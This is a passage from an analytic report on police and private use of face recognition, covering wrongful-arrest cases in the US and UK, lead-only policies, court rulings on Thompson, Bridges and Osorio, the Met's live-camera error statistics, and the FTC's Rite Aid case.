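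Other checks might have found the real man. He collected his food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered through an app or online, where an account would include payment or contact details. Older footage might have shown a regular customer's face more clearly. Dillon's lawyers believe police sought neither the account details nor the older footage. They also say that police never showed the girl any photographs and that O'Connell didn't check Dillon's phone location. The file contains no entries between 19 January and 31 July 2024, when O'Connell asked for a warrant.

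The application to the judge allegedly omitted Dillon's denial and scar, the number-plate result, the poor quality of the images, the "regular customer" remark and the distance to Fort Myers. It described the line-up as sequential, although Wilson had also seen the photographs side by side. It also stated that Wilson had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". A reader would take the face search match and Wilson's identification as separate evidence against Dillon, although the match had led to the identification.

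Unlike some detectives, O'Connell disclosed the face search. The disclosure didn't help much, because a judge who reads "93% match" without knowing about the photographed screen or the other candidates is likely to give it too much weight. The distance from Fort Myers and the word "regular" would have helped the judge more than a technical explanation of the score.

### What Lipps and Choudhury add

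The search can also start with a picture of someone other than the culprit. In Fargo, North Dakota, a woman used false identification to steal from several banks. According to Angela Lipps's lawsuit, as described by Wendela in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*, police in neighbouring West Fargo searched with the photograph from a fake ID, not a confirmed image of the thief, and got back a social media picture of Lipps. A fake ID can carry a stranger's photograph, so even a correct match could lead police to an innocent woman, and a better algorithm would not solve that problem.

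Lipps lived in Tennessee, where federal marshals arrested her in July 2025. She spent nearly four months in jail there before officers flew her to North Dakota, where she spent about two more. Prosecutors dismissed the charges after her lawyer produced bank records showing that she was in Tennessee during the thefts. She says she lost her home and her car. The distance between the two states should have prompted a check before her arrest, and it also prolonged her detention.

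Fargo and its detective deny breaking the law. They say he used other investigative methods alongside the match and didn't present Lipps as positively identified, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. But the city acknowledges that its police had no formal written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training on it. Another agency had run the search, so the detective had to judge a result from a system his department didn't operate.

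No judge was involved in Alvi Choudhury's arrest in England, because police there can arrest someone on reasonable suspicion without a warrant. Officers arrested him at home in Southampton in January 2026 over a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited, after a retrospective face search by Thames Valley Police. The force defended the arrest by saying that its officers had made their own visual comparison with the footage after the match. A second look at the face can catch an obvious error, but it can't corroborate the match, because the officers were comparing pictures that the software had already judged similar. They could have sought corroboration by asking him where he had been that day.

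### A Kentucky judge objects

These failures also happen with good pictures. On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspect cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, with a fake Texas driving licence, and the bank's cameras had an unobstructed view of his face. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, a detailed Spanish-language account of the case, Detective Ryan Kilmer allegedly ran a still through face recognition software, which linked it to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer then allegedly concluded, for reasons the record doesn't explain, that the profile was Osorio's too.

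Images in the case file show that Osorio and the suspect were both black men with facial hair, but their head shapes, haircuts, features and skin tones differed. Kilmer nevertheless swore that the two matched. He told the court that he had found the mugshot with investigative tools and did not mention face recognition. Police arrested Osorio, a Nebraska resident, in Florida on 9 January 2025, and he was in custody until 24 January. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the suspect presented the cheque.

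Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let the case proceed. He held that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures, forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

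A warrant normally defeats a claim for false arrest. It doesn't if the officer obtained it through statements that he knew were false or misleading, or that he made with reckless disregard for the truth, and the rest of his evidence would not have shown probable cause. Meredith found that Osorio's allegations fit this exception. Without the photo match, Kilmer's statement described a crime but didn't connect Osorio to it. Kilmer relied on an earlier case in which an officer had failed to verify information from an FBI file. Meredith replied that failing to check the FBI's work is materially different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI result, and that nobody in the earlier case had accused the officer of misleading a judge.

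Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. He argued that no court had declared it unconstitutional to base probable cause on face recognition alone. Meredith thought earlier rulings against unreliable evidence and recklessly false statements were enough to establish the right. He added that some violations are so obvious that no similar precedent is needed, and gave the example of a detective who arrests a passer-by on the advice of a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. He accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but he objected to trusting either one without question. That objection would still apply to a much more accurate tool.

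Florence's own policy allowed police to use face recognition for leads, but not as a basis for probable cause without further investigation. The judge reasoned that the policy had put Detective Kilmer on notice of this limit, which counted against the detective.

The ruling is narrow. At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still get immunity if the evidence shows he did more than Osorio alleges. Meredith also didn't have to decide how much corroboration would have been enough, or whether a line-up built around the match would count as corroboration.

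Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. A face search had put her photograph in a line-up, and the victim picked her. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed the suit in August 2025, finding that Woodruff's lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The ACLU (2024) had argued in a supporting brief that witness identifications based solely on a face search are inherently suggestive.

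The two decisions are consistent, since Woodruff's victim had seen the carjacker and Osorio's detective allegedly had no witness. But police could draw a bad lesson from them, because a detective who relies only on the software's result risks a lawsuit, while one who also holds a contaminated line-up may avoid one. Dillon's case is closer to Woodruff's in this respect. Neither decision binds Florida's federal courts, but his lawyers will probably need to show that the omissions from the warrant application mattered, not just that the match was wrong.

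### Lead-only rules, on paper and in practice

Many departments have a policy of treating a face match only as an investigative lead. Jacksonville Beach's policy called results "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to make their own identity determination. O'Connell could argue that he complied, because he got a witness identification before asking for a warrant. According to the ACLU, the policy didn't specify what corroboration police needed, how to build a line-up after a face search, or who had to review the case before it went to a judge.

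The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, told local news that if an officer offered him a face match as probable cause, he would "probably kick you out of my office", Reason reports. His sergeant nevertheless allegedly sent a bare "93% match" to another department. Nothing in the process required anyone to ask Waters.

New York's police department also states that a match doesn't establish probable cause by itself. Its officers still arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a face search and a line-up, although he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described. Department policy permits this sequence, and police already had the height and weight information that should have ruled him out.

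Even a clear rule may give the arrested person no remedy. A model policy hosted by the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) provides that a breach "can only form the basis for internal discipline and/or criminal charges". Under such a clause, a department that doesn't want to discipline its detective can leave the rule unenforced. Meredith's decision partly avoids this problem because he treated Florence's policy as evidence of what Kilmer knew, rather than as a right that Osorio could enforce.

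A lead-only rule can change outcomes only if someone outside the investigation can stop the warrant. In Dillon's case, the request went to the State Attorney's Office and then to a judge. Both could have stopped it, but they apparently lacked the information they needed. A short form could have supplied it by requiring the detective to list all evidence not derived from the match and all evidence against the match. O'Connell would have had almost nothing to put on the first list and would have had to disclose evidence that undermined the match on the second.

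### Detroit after the Williams settlement

Detroit restricts police use of face searches more than most cities do. In a 2024 settlement, it paid Williams $300,000 and accepted rules that a court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face search, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They may hold a line-up only if independent and reliable evidence already links the person to the crime. The settlement also requires training on the technology's risks and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant.

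The line-up rule is the most important part because it bans arrests based only on a match followed by a line-up, which lead-only policies still allow. It also forces detectives to look for other evidence before a witness says she is 100% sure, because doubts are much harder to take seriously after that. Indiana has a similar ban, according to the ACLU.

Detroit's use of the tool then fell to nine searches in 2025, which produced one lead. The low number suggests that detectives have largely stopped requesting searches, rather than that analysts now reject weak matches, since better review would reduce leads and arrests but wouldn't by itself reduce searches. The settlement may have been meant to discourage some searches. A detective with a blurred picture and no other evidence has less reason to request one if he can't take the result to a witness.

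Nine searches with one lead are too few to show much about the analysts. New York's police department reported 2,510 possible matches from 9,850 requests in 2019, or about one in four. At that rate, nine searches would produce one lead or none about 30% of the time. Nine searches are also too few to show that the rules work, even though none is known to have led to a wrongful arrest. If one search in a hundred led to a wrongful arrest, nine searches would probably produce none.

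A useful test would compare similar crimes before and after the settlement: how many police solved, how often analysts refused to pass on a name, and what independent evidence detectives found before a line-up. If police now solve fewer of these crimes, Detroit's protection has left some unsolved, and residents should know how many; if police solve as many as before, losing the searches has done little harm.

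### What police gain, and how many arrests go wrong

A face search helps police most when a camera has recorded someone nobody can name. In February 2024, hours after a man was killed on a Cleveland street, police obtained video from a nearby shop, and a state agency used it to search Clearview AI, a commercial face recognition service. The results included Qeyeon Tolbert. Police later searched his home and found a gun that they say was the murder weapon, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. If they are right, the software helped to find a killer. A matching weapon would also corroborate the search result, because it is evidence that doesn't depend on Tolbert's appearance.

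Police needed a warrant to find the gun, but they didn't tell the judge who issued it about the face search. Concealing the search put at risk the evidence it had helped police find, and a trial judge excluded it. The ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* records that an appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025 and sent the case back. NACDL, the national association of criminal defence lawyers, filed a brief in a further appeal in April 2026.

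New York's 2019 figures suggest how often such help might be available. The department's possible matches included 68 in murder cases and 66 in rape cases. A possible match doesn't mean a solved case, since it may be wrong or may name someone police already suspected. Published figures on how many crimes police solved only because of a search are hard to find, though departments that want to defend the tool have an obvious reason to collect them.

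Police can also point out that other ways of identifying suspects lead to mistakes. O'Connell first sent a bulletin asking if anyone at neighbouring agencies recognised the man, and an officer could have named an innocent person from memory. But that officer would probably have thought of someone local, while a statewide database can return a lookalike from anywhere in Florida. This makes the database more useful for finding a travelling criminal, but also more likely to return a man with no connection to the town.

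Fifteen known wrongful arrests since 2019 is a small number if New York alone made nearly 10,000 requests in one year. Reason reported at least 14 in June 2026, while Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reported at least 15. Dillon's lawyers don't name Osorio or a Reno man whose arrest began with a casino's own system among their cases, so the total may already be higher.

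Nobody can calculate an error rate from these counts, because the number of searches nationwide and the number of wrongful arrests that never came to light are both unknown. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes undisclosed face searches as one of the main ways that hidden AI enters criminal cases. A defendant who reads only that a detective used investigative tools may never learn that police identified him through a face search. Known cases can also take years to emerge. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident wanted in Maryland, in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026.

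## Live face recognition by London's Metropolitan Police

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes how many faces its live cameras scan and how many false alerts they raise. Comparable counts are missing for American face searches. The Met's officers must look at every alert before they approach anyone, and unlike a detective with an old photograph, they can ask the person in front of them who he is.

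### From the watchlist to the conversation

The Met began trials of live face recognition in 2016 and has used it routinely since January 2020. The High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes the policy the Met adopted in September 2024. Police may set up the cameras at a hotspot for crime or missing people, to protect an event or critical infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests that a particular person on the watchlist will appear. A senior officer must authorise each deployment and judge it proportionate.

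Staff build a watchlist for each deployment. At a crime hotspot, it can include people suspected of the kinds of crime common there, suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, and people under certain court orders. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission found that the lists averaged 15,537 people across 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. Police must delete each list within 24 hours. The software blurs the faces of people who don't match and deletes their templates immediately.

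The similarity threshold for an alert has been 0.64 since July 2024. An alert sends the two pictures to officers near the cameras, usually on a handheld device. The officers compare the faces, consider whether the lighting, the camera or something about the person could have produced the alert, and decide whether the match is "viable". If they think it is, under the policy they are generally expected to speak to the person, but an alert must never automatically lead to a stop.

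Officers can then ask for a name, look at identity documents and check police records. Under the policy, an alert alone isn't sufficient grounds to arrest, search or detain anyone. But if someone doesn't cooperate, an officer who honestly believes he must use his powers before checking may do so and check afterwards. An innocent person who is angry at being stopped can also look uncooperative, so this exception could remove the safeguard from someone who needs it.

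Officers' review of alerts depends on their training. The ICO audited the Met and found that it doesn't refresh its training on live face recognition or officially record who has completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The regulator still rated the live system "reasonable". Its three urgent recommendations all concerned retrospective searches, the kind that led another force to arrest Alvi Choudhury.

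### Two measures of the same system

The Metropolitan Police's fullest recent account, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), reports 962 arrests from September 2024 to September 2025, over a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls. BBC News reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised ten false alerts.

More recent totals are less complete. The system scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025 and led to more than 1,100 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. By November 2026 the Met was claiming more than 3,000 arrests in two years, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. The Met had not published another annual report by early that month.

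The Met's arrest count also allows a rough estimate of minimum precision, the share of alerts that are correct. If each of the 962 arrests followed a separate correct alert, and ten alerts were false, at least about 99% of alerts were correct.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, 1 January to 10 September 2024 | not given | 2.1% of alerts | 33,435 | 97.9% |
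| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | about 300,000 | at least 99% |
| Met, fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 470,000 | at least 99% |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | over 500,000 | 0% |

Croydon and the railway stations had almost the same false-alert rate. But the Croydon cameras led to 173 arrests, while the longer count from the stations still includes only one alert, which was false. Either hardly anyone on the watchlist passed through the stations or the system missed those who did, and neither measure can show which.

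The Met's precision in 2024 was much higher than in the worked example at the start because a larger share of the people it scanned were on its watchlists. In the example, only 5 of 100,000 passers-by were on the watchlist. The Met had one false alert per 33,435 faces, and false alerts made up 2.1% of all alerts, so the system correctly flagged about one passer-by in 700. The Met uses long watchlists and deploys the system where it expects to find the people on them.

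Between the first and second rows, the false-alert rate fell by about 90%, while precision rose by only about one percentage point because it was already high. The Met raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024, which probably explains much of the fall. The higher threshold must also have prevented some correct alerts, but the published figures don't include listed people who walked past unnoticed.

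Arrests are also an imperfect measure of benefit. Some correct alerts are for people under court orders, whom officers have no reason to arrest if they are obeying the order. An arrest does not establish guilt either, though the Met says that of more than 1,400 people arrested since it began counting, over 1,000 have been charged or cautioned. That is a substantial result, even if police would eventually have found some of them by other means.

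### Eight of the ten false alerts

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the Met's annual report were Black. The force replied that this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalance was not statistically significant.

Ten false alerts can be enough to show a large racial imbalance, but only if they are compared with the right group. About 13.5% of Londoners were Black in the 2021 census. If false alerts fell on Londoners at random, the chance that at least eight of ten would involve Black people would be about four in a million. If half the people passing the cameras were Black, the chance would rise to about 5%. On a standard two-sided test, the result stops being significant once the Black share of the comparison group reaches roughly 44%.

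The Met's reply is therefore right only if a very large share of the people it scanned were Black, or if it used some other comparison. Cameras in particular neighbourhoods don't scan a random sample of Londoners, so the census is a poor guide to who was scanned. The force can't look up the ethnicity of the people it scanned because it deletes their data immediately, but it could ask observers to estimate the mix at a sample of deployments. That would help more than waiting for further false alerts.

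Even a clear imbalance wouldn't prove that the algorithm is at fault, because the locations or the watchlist could explain it. A watchlist with many Black men on it gives a Black passer-by more chances to resemble someone. Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director of performance, told the High Court that NPL's tests found no significant differences in error rates by race or gender. But those tests don't settle the matter either, because the errors appeared only when the Met scanned millions of people. NPL found no false alerts at 0.64, the threshold the Met now uses, so it had no errors to compare between groups.

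The cause of a wrong flag may matter less to the person flagged than the result. If Black Londoners face more mistaken stops because of where police put the cameras, a fairer algorithm won't fix that disparity.

### How much the officers' check catches

Holgate and Farbey report that the Met recorded 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025, four of which led to no contact with the person. Comparing the pictures therefore prevented contact in at most a third of false alerts. The true share may be lower, since some of those four people could have walked away before officers reached them.

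If officers kept every correct alert and two-thirds of the false ones, their review would multiply the odds that an alert was correct by only 1.5. In the worked example, review had to multiply those odds by 25 to make an alert as likely right as wrong. The Met can manage with such weak review because the software makes so few mistakes. An officer could therefore work a dozen deployments without seeing a false alert, and may reasonably come to expect the next match to be right.

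Most of the useful checking seems to happen after the stop, when officers talk to the person on the street. None of the 12 false alerts led to an arrest, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. These conversations protect innocent people from arrest, but those people have to help show that the alert was wrong.

### The trials that Fussey and Murray watched

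The software was much less reliable during the trials. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, observed six of them in 2018 and 2019 and published an independent report with the Met's cooperation. They were able to assess 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26, but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, eight had been correctly identified and 14 had not.

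Only eight of the 42 alerts, or 19%, were therefore verifiably correct. The Met objected to this method and preferred to divide errors by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000. Both calculations were sound, but the first measures how many alerts were verifiably correct, while the second measures how often scanning a face led to an error.

Fussey and Murray thought that officers tended to presume they should intervene once the system raised an alert. Officers in the street sometimes moved to stop people before colleagues in the control room had finished assessing the match. But the review wasn't purely nominal, since officers rejected 16 alerts. If all 16 were false, officers caught slightly more than half of the 30 known errors, and review roughly doubled the odds that an alert was correct. That is a somewhat better filter than the 2025 figures suggest, perhaps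 because poorer software makes more obvious mistakes.

The researchers also found that police had stopped people over matters the courts had already resolved. Such a stop is a mistake even when the face match is correct. Building a new list for each deployment should reduce the problem if the police records used to make it are up to date.

Since then, the Met has adopted newer software and a higher threshold, and has published rules about who can go on a watchlist. Under its written policy, officers should no longer treat an alert as an automatic reason to stop someone. They are still expected to speak to the person, but now after comparing the pictures. That expectation is easier to defend when 99% of alerts are right than when 19% are.

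### Shaun Thompson and his brother

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner in his late thirties, walked past cameras near London Bridge station on his way back from a shift with Street Fathers, a group that works to keep young people away from knife crime. Officers told him he was a wanted man. He later told the BBC that when he asked what for, they replied "that's what we're here to find out" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*).

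The system had matched Thompson to his brother, whom a court wanted for breaching bail. Police suspected the brother of seriously injuring Thompson. The officers doubted that they had the right man, but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The stop lasted about 30 minutes.

Thompson says in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today's judgment* that he cooperated and that his bank cards and passport didn't convince the officers. The High Court gave a slightly different account, in which the officers ended the stop after checking the Police National Computer's information on his brother, and a picture of Thompson's passport on his phone confirmed his identity.

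The officers had some reason for caution, because a wanted man could carry his brother's bank cards, and a passport photograph is weak evidence when two men look alike. Only information about the two brothers could establish which one they had stopped, and the police had that information in their records. Checking those records before asking for fingerprints could have shortened the stop and spared the man the threat of arrest.

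His case also shows that the risk of a false alert varies from person to person, even if the average is one per 300,000 faces. Most people don't look enough like anyone on the list to set off an alert, but the brother of a listed man may set one off whenever he passes a camera. After a mistaken stop, the police could record that the two men look alike and show that note with any later alert. This would mean keeping data on an innocent man, so he should be able to refuse.

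### What the courts decided

In the leading earlier case, *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 in favour of Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, against South Wales Police. The court found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups.

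South Wales Police had argued that human operators guarded against bias, because two people, at least one of them a police officer, reviewed a match before anyone acted on it. The judges accepted that this was an important safeguard and might often prevent an unlawful result. But they held that it didn't satisfy the equality duty, because people also make mistakes, particularly in identifying faces, and the force still had to find out whether its software was biased. The distinction is sound, because an officer who rejects a bad match protects one person but can't tell from that match whether the system makes more mistakes with one group than another.

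Thompson brought a claim in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Met replaced its policy that September and later paid him a settlement. The new policy removed broad watchlist categories such as "associates" of other listed people, according to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over*. Thompson and Carlo withdrew their challenge to the old policy as part of the settlement, so the court never ruled on whether his stop was lawful.

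They then challenged the new policy, arguing that it still gave officers too much freedom to choose where to put cameras. Their expert, Martin Utley, estimated that hotspots and the routes into them covered 85% of the Met's area, or 62% when he counted only roads and paths. The Met estimated that the places in hotspots where it could actually set up cameras made up 7.6% of London. Holgate and Farbey thought Utley's percentages didn't help, since rules can cover a large area and still limit what officers may do.

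The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. Its *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the rules on purpose, watchlists, locations and authorisation together prevented arbitrary decisions, and that they fixed the gaps the Court of Appeal had found in *Bridges*. Thompson said the same day that he had decided to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal.

The police won on a narrower point than some of the reaction suggested. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, said the ruling confirmed that the force was right to use the technology, but the judges stressed that they weren't deciding its merits. The claimants didn't argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the equality duty. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, observes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered, including whether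 about a thousand arrests a year justify scanning millions of people. The judges also refused to consider evidence about how officers apply the policy, so their decision can't show that the officers' check works.

### The government's plans

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police face recognition yet. On 4 November 2026 the government announced in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* that it would introduce one. The rules would form part of a Police Reform Bill, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. They would require police to use the technology proportionately and on the basis of intelligence, and to show independent evidence that it isn't biased by age, gender or race. A new regulator could pause deployments and would consult on a code of practice.

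The power to pause deployments could matter most, because the Met's own commanders now decide whether to stop. But much is still undecided. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked which safeguards would be in the law itself and which only in the code, how police would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the regulator would have enough money and expertise. Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice offer little legal accountability when police breach them, and wants expansion to stop until the safeguards exist.

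The announced measures focus on the software and the decision to deploy it rather than on the officer who checks the alert. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires two people to confirm some matches. A second officer who saw the same two pictures would probably add little. Requiring officers to check the listed person's record before asking for fingerprints might have helped Thompson more.

Police also want to share watchlists. Ben Russell, the national policing lead for face recognition, told LBC in *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital* that the watchlist for a football match between London and Manchester teams should include people wanted in either city. He would leave out people from areas with no connection to the match. That limit matters because, in NPL's tests at a threshold of 0.6, lengthening the list from 1,000 people to 10,000 produced ten times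 as many false alerts.

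## Exclusion lists in casinos and shops

A casino can put someone on its watchlist for falling asleep on the premises. It does not need a court order or a senior police officer's authorisation to do so, yet police may act on the alerts. In September 2023, police in Reno, Nevada, jailed a delivery driver after a casino's software matched him to a man the casino had banned for sleeping there.

### How a face gets onto a private list

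Owners have long been able to ban people from their premises, and someone who returns after a formal notice may be committing trespass. Without software, enforcing a ban depends on a guard remembering the person's face. Face recognition lets a business enforce the ban in every branch, including those where no employee has seen the person before.

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, ran such a list from 2012 to 2020. It enrolled people it believed had committed or attempted a crime in one of its stores, along with their names and any criminal record information it had. The trade magazine Progressive Grocer reports that the company collected tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. According to *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, a summary of the case by the law firm Manatt, employees got an email or phone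 notification when a customer matched an entry, and the company directed them to act against that customer.

An exclusion list can produce wrong matches, where the customer isn't the person on the list, and wrong entries, where the customer is that person but did nothing to deserve a ban. Comparing two photographs can catch a wrong match but not a wrong entry, because both photographs of a wrongly listed customer show the same person. To find a wrong entry, someone has to check the footage or till record from the original incident.

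Casinos and shops can both expect more false alerts the longer they keep entries on their lists. A shop that adds ten faces a week and deletes each after a year has about 520 on its list. If it never deletes any, it has 2,600 after five years and can expect roughly five times as many false alerts from the same customers. Old entries are also harder to dispute, since the shop may no longer have the footage.

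### Jason Killinger at the Peppermill

Killinger, a long-haul driver for UPS, stopped at the Peppermill casino during a break on 17 September 2023. The casino's software matched him to a man identified in court papers as M.E., whom the casino had barred months earlier. Security staff stopped Killinger and called the police, who sent Richard Jager, a new officer.

Killinger was carrying a Nevada driving licence that had his name and photograph and met the federal Real ID standard. He says he also tried to show Jager a UPS pay stub and his vehicle's registration. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino* quotes the body-camera recording, in which Jager concedes that Killinger might have a doppelgänger but tells him the software "says it's a 100% match".

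Jager phoned his supervisor, Sergeant Carl DeSantis, about the conflict between the match and the documents. DeSantis told him to make the arrest so that a fingerprint search could confirm who the man was, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Jager replied that he suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driving licences.

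The fingerprints cleared Killinger. By then he had spent 11 hours in detention, four of them in handcuffs, according to his lawsuit, as described in a Casino.org report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. He says the handcuffs left him with bruises and shoulder pain. His lawyer, Keyser-Cooper (2026), alleges in *Complaint* that he would have received only a citation if he had falsely said he was M.E.

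An attorney in the city prosecutor's office then couldn't confirm that Killinger was M.E. and referred the case to Detective Monique Sheahan. She watched body-camera footage of the man who had received the trespass notice and saw that he wasn't Killinger. She also found no evidence of a conspiracy at the DMV. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1311* (2025), she testified that a supervisor ordered her not to write a report on her finding that Jager had wrongly jailed Killinger. Her review could correct the case against Killinger, but without a report other officers were unlikely to learn from it.

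### How the alert gained authority

Jager seems to have taken "100%" to mean certainty, when it was only a similarity score. A former Peppermill guard has since sworn that he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%, some for people who looked nothing like the person on the list. He estimates that up to half the alerts on his shifts were false, while the casino's security director testified to a false positive rate of about 10%. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports both figures. The guard is relying on memory and the director has a reason to defend his system, but even at the lower rate a match is far from certain.

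Suppose the director meant that one alert in ten is false, that one banned man in a hundred would carry a convincing licence in another name, and that 95% of innocent customers carry their own. Seeing such a licence should then cut the chance that the customer is the banned man from 90% to about 9%, or from 50% to about 1% with the guard's figure of one in two. These assumptions are invented, but Jager's conclusion would be reasonable only if fake licences good enough to pass as Real IDs were very common among people banned for sleeping in casinos.

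Jager instead explained the licence away. On the recording he says that a reasonable person would look at the software, the pictures and "even your driver's license picture" and conclude that all three showed the same man. But the licence photograph resembled Killinger because it was his licence, so it added nothing to the case that he was M.E. Jager also believed that an insider at the DMV could supply genuine documents in a false name. He therefore treated the best evidence of Killinger's innocence as a sign of a more serious crime, and no document in Killinger's wallet could have changed his mind.

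The casino's call also made the match look stronger. Police often act on reports from shops and casinos, which is sensible because an employee has usually seen something. But an officer arriving at the scene can find it hard to tell whether a guard is a witness who recognised M.E. from memory or is repeating the software's result, knowing him only from the picture on the alert.

DeSantis, who was on the phone, had less information than Jager, but his instruction gave the arrest a supervisor's approval. The instruction had some merit, since fingerprints are much better evidence than a face match, and they did settle the question. But he used an arrest to obtain evidence that police should have had before making one. Nobody was in danger, so officers had time to ask the casino for its pictures of M.E. or look for the footage that Sheahan later watched.

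The written record may have made the case look stronger than it was. Killinger accuses Jager of knowingly making the false claim, in his incident report and arrest declaration, that the identity documents conflicted and at least one appeared fraudulent. A prosecutor who read only those papers would have seen what looked like two separate pieces of evidence, a face match and a fake ID, but Jager's only reason to doubt the ID seems to have been the match.

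### The city's position and the lawsuit

At his deposition on 22 January 2026, Jager took full responsibility. According to Killinger's amended complaint, Jager testified that the arrest should never have happened, because a face match needs corroboration and he had none. He also testified that Reno police customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification, and he has said that he made up to hundreds of such arrests. He has since attended training and says he would decide differently now.

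Reno police had no policy on using these matches, but Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight* mentions a federal template that already described face search results as leads that don't establish probable cause. The city's attorneys suggest in court filings that police considered the casino's software "so reliable" that officers would ask the Peppermill for help identifying suspects. That supports Jager's claim to have acted in good faith, but it helps the city less, because it suggests that officers regularly relied on a private system whose error rate the department had apparently never checked.

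The city has declined to answer press questions about the case. Its attorneys alleged in court papers that Keyser-Cooper had conspired with Bob Conrad, an editor at the local news outlet This Is Reno. In a podcast episode, This Is Reno (2026) calls those statements false. The dispute has no bearing on what evidence Jager had when he made the arrest.

Killinger settled with the Peppermill for an undisclosed sum. In March 2026 Judge Miranda Du held that Jager has qualified immunity for the arrest. She let other claims against him proceed, including malicious prosecution and fabrication of evidence, and allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant over its training of officers. By October Killinger's lawyers had asked her to find the city liable without a jury trial. A policing expert they hired argues that the arrest would have broken Nevada law even if Killinger had been M.E.

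*Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, have also taken up his case. The groups argue in their brief that different algorithms can give very different similarity scores. Biometric Update calls this questionable, because accurate algorithms tend to produce similar results. But accurate products can still score on different scales, as ROC warns in its glossary, so the groups seem right on this point. Both sides accept that a match can't stand alone as evidence.

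### What the FTC found at Rite Aid

The Reno lawsuit concerns one arrest, but in December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case about how Rite Aid had run its list across the company. The FTC's central charge was that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid failed at almost every stage. The company didn't keep low-quality pictures out of the system, which made false alerts more likely. It didn't assess the technology's accuracy before using it, and afterwards it didn't enforce any procedure for tracking how often alerts were false or what employees did about them. It also failed to train employees properly or tell them that alerts could be wrong. A later version let employees report a "bad match", but Rite Aid didn't enforce its requirement that they do so, and it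 therefore lacked reports that could have identified which entries produced the most bad matches.

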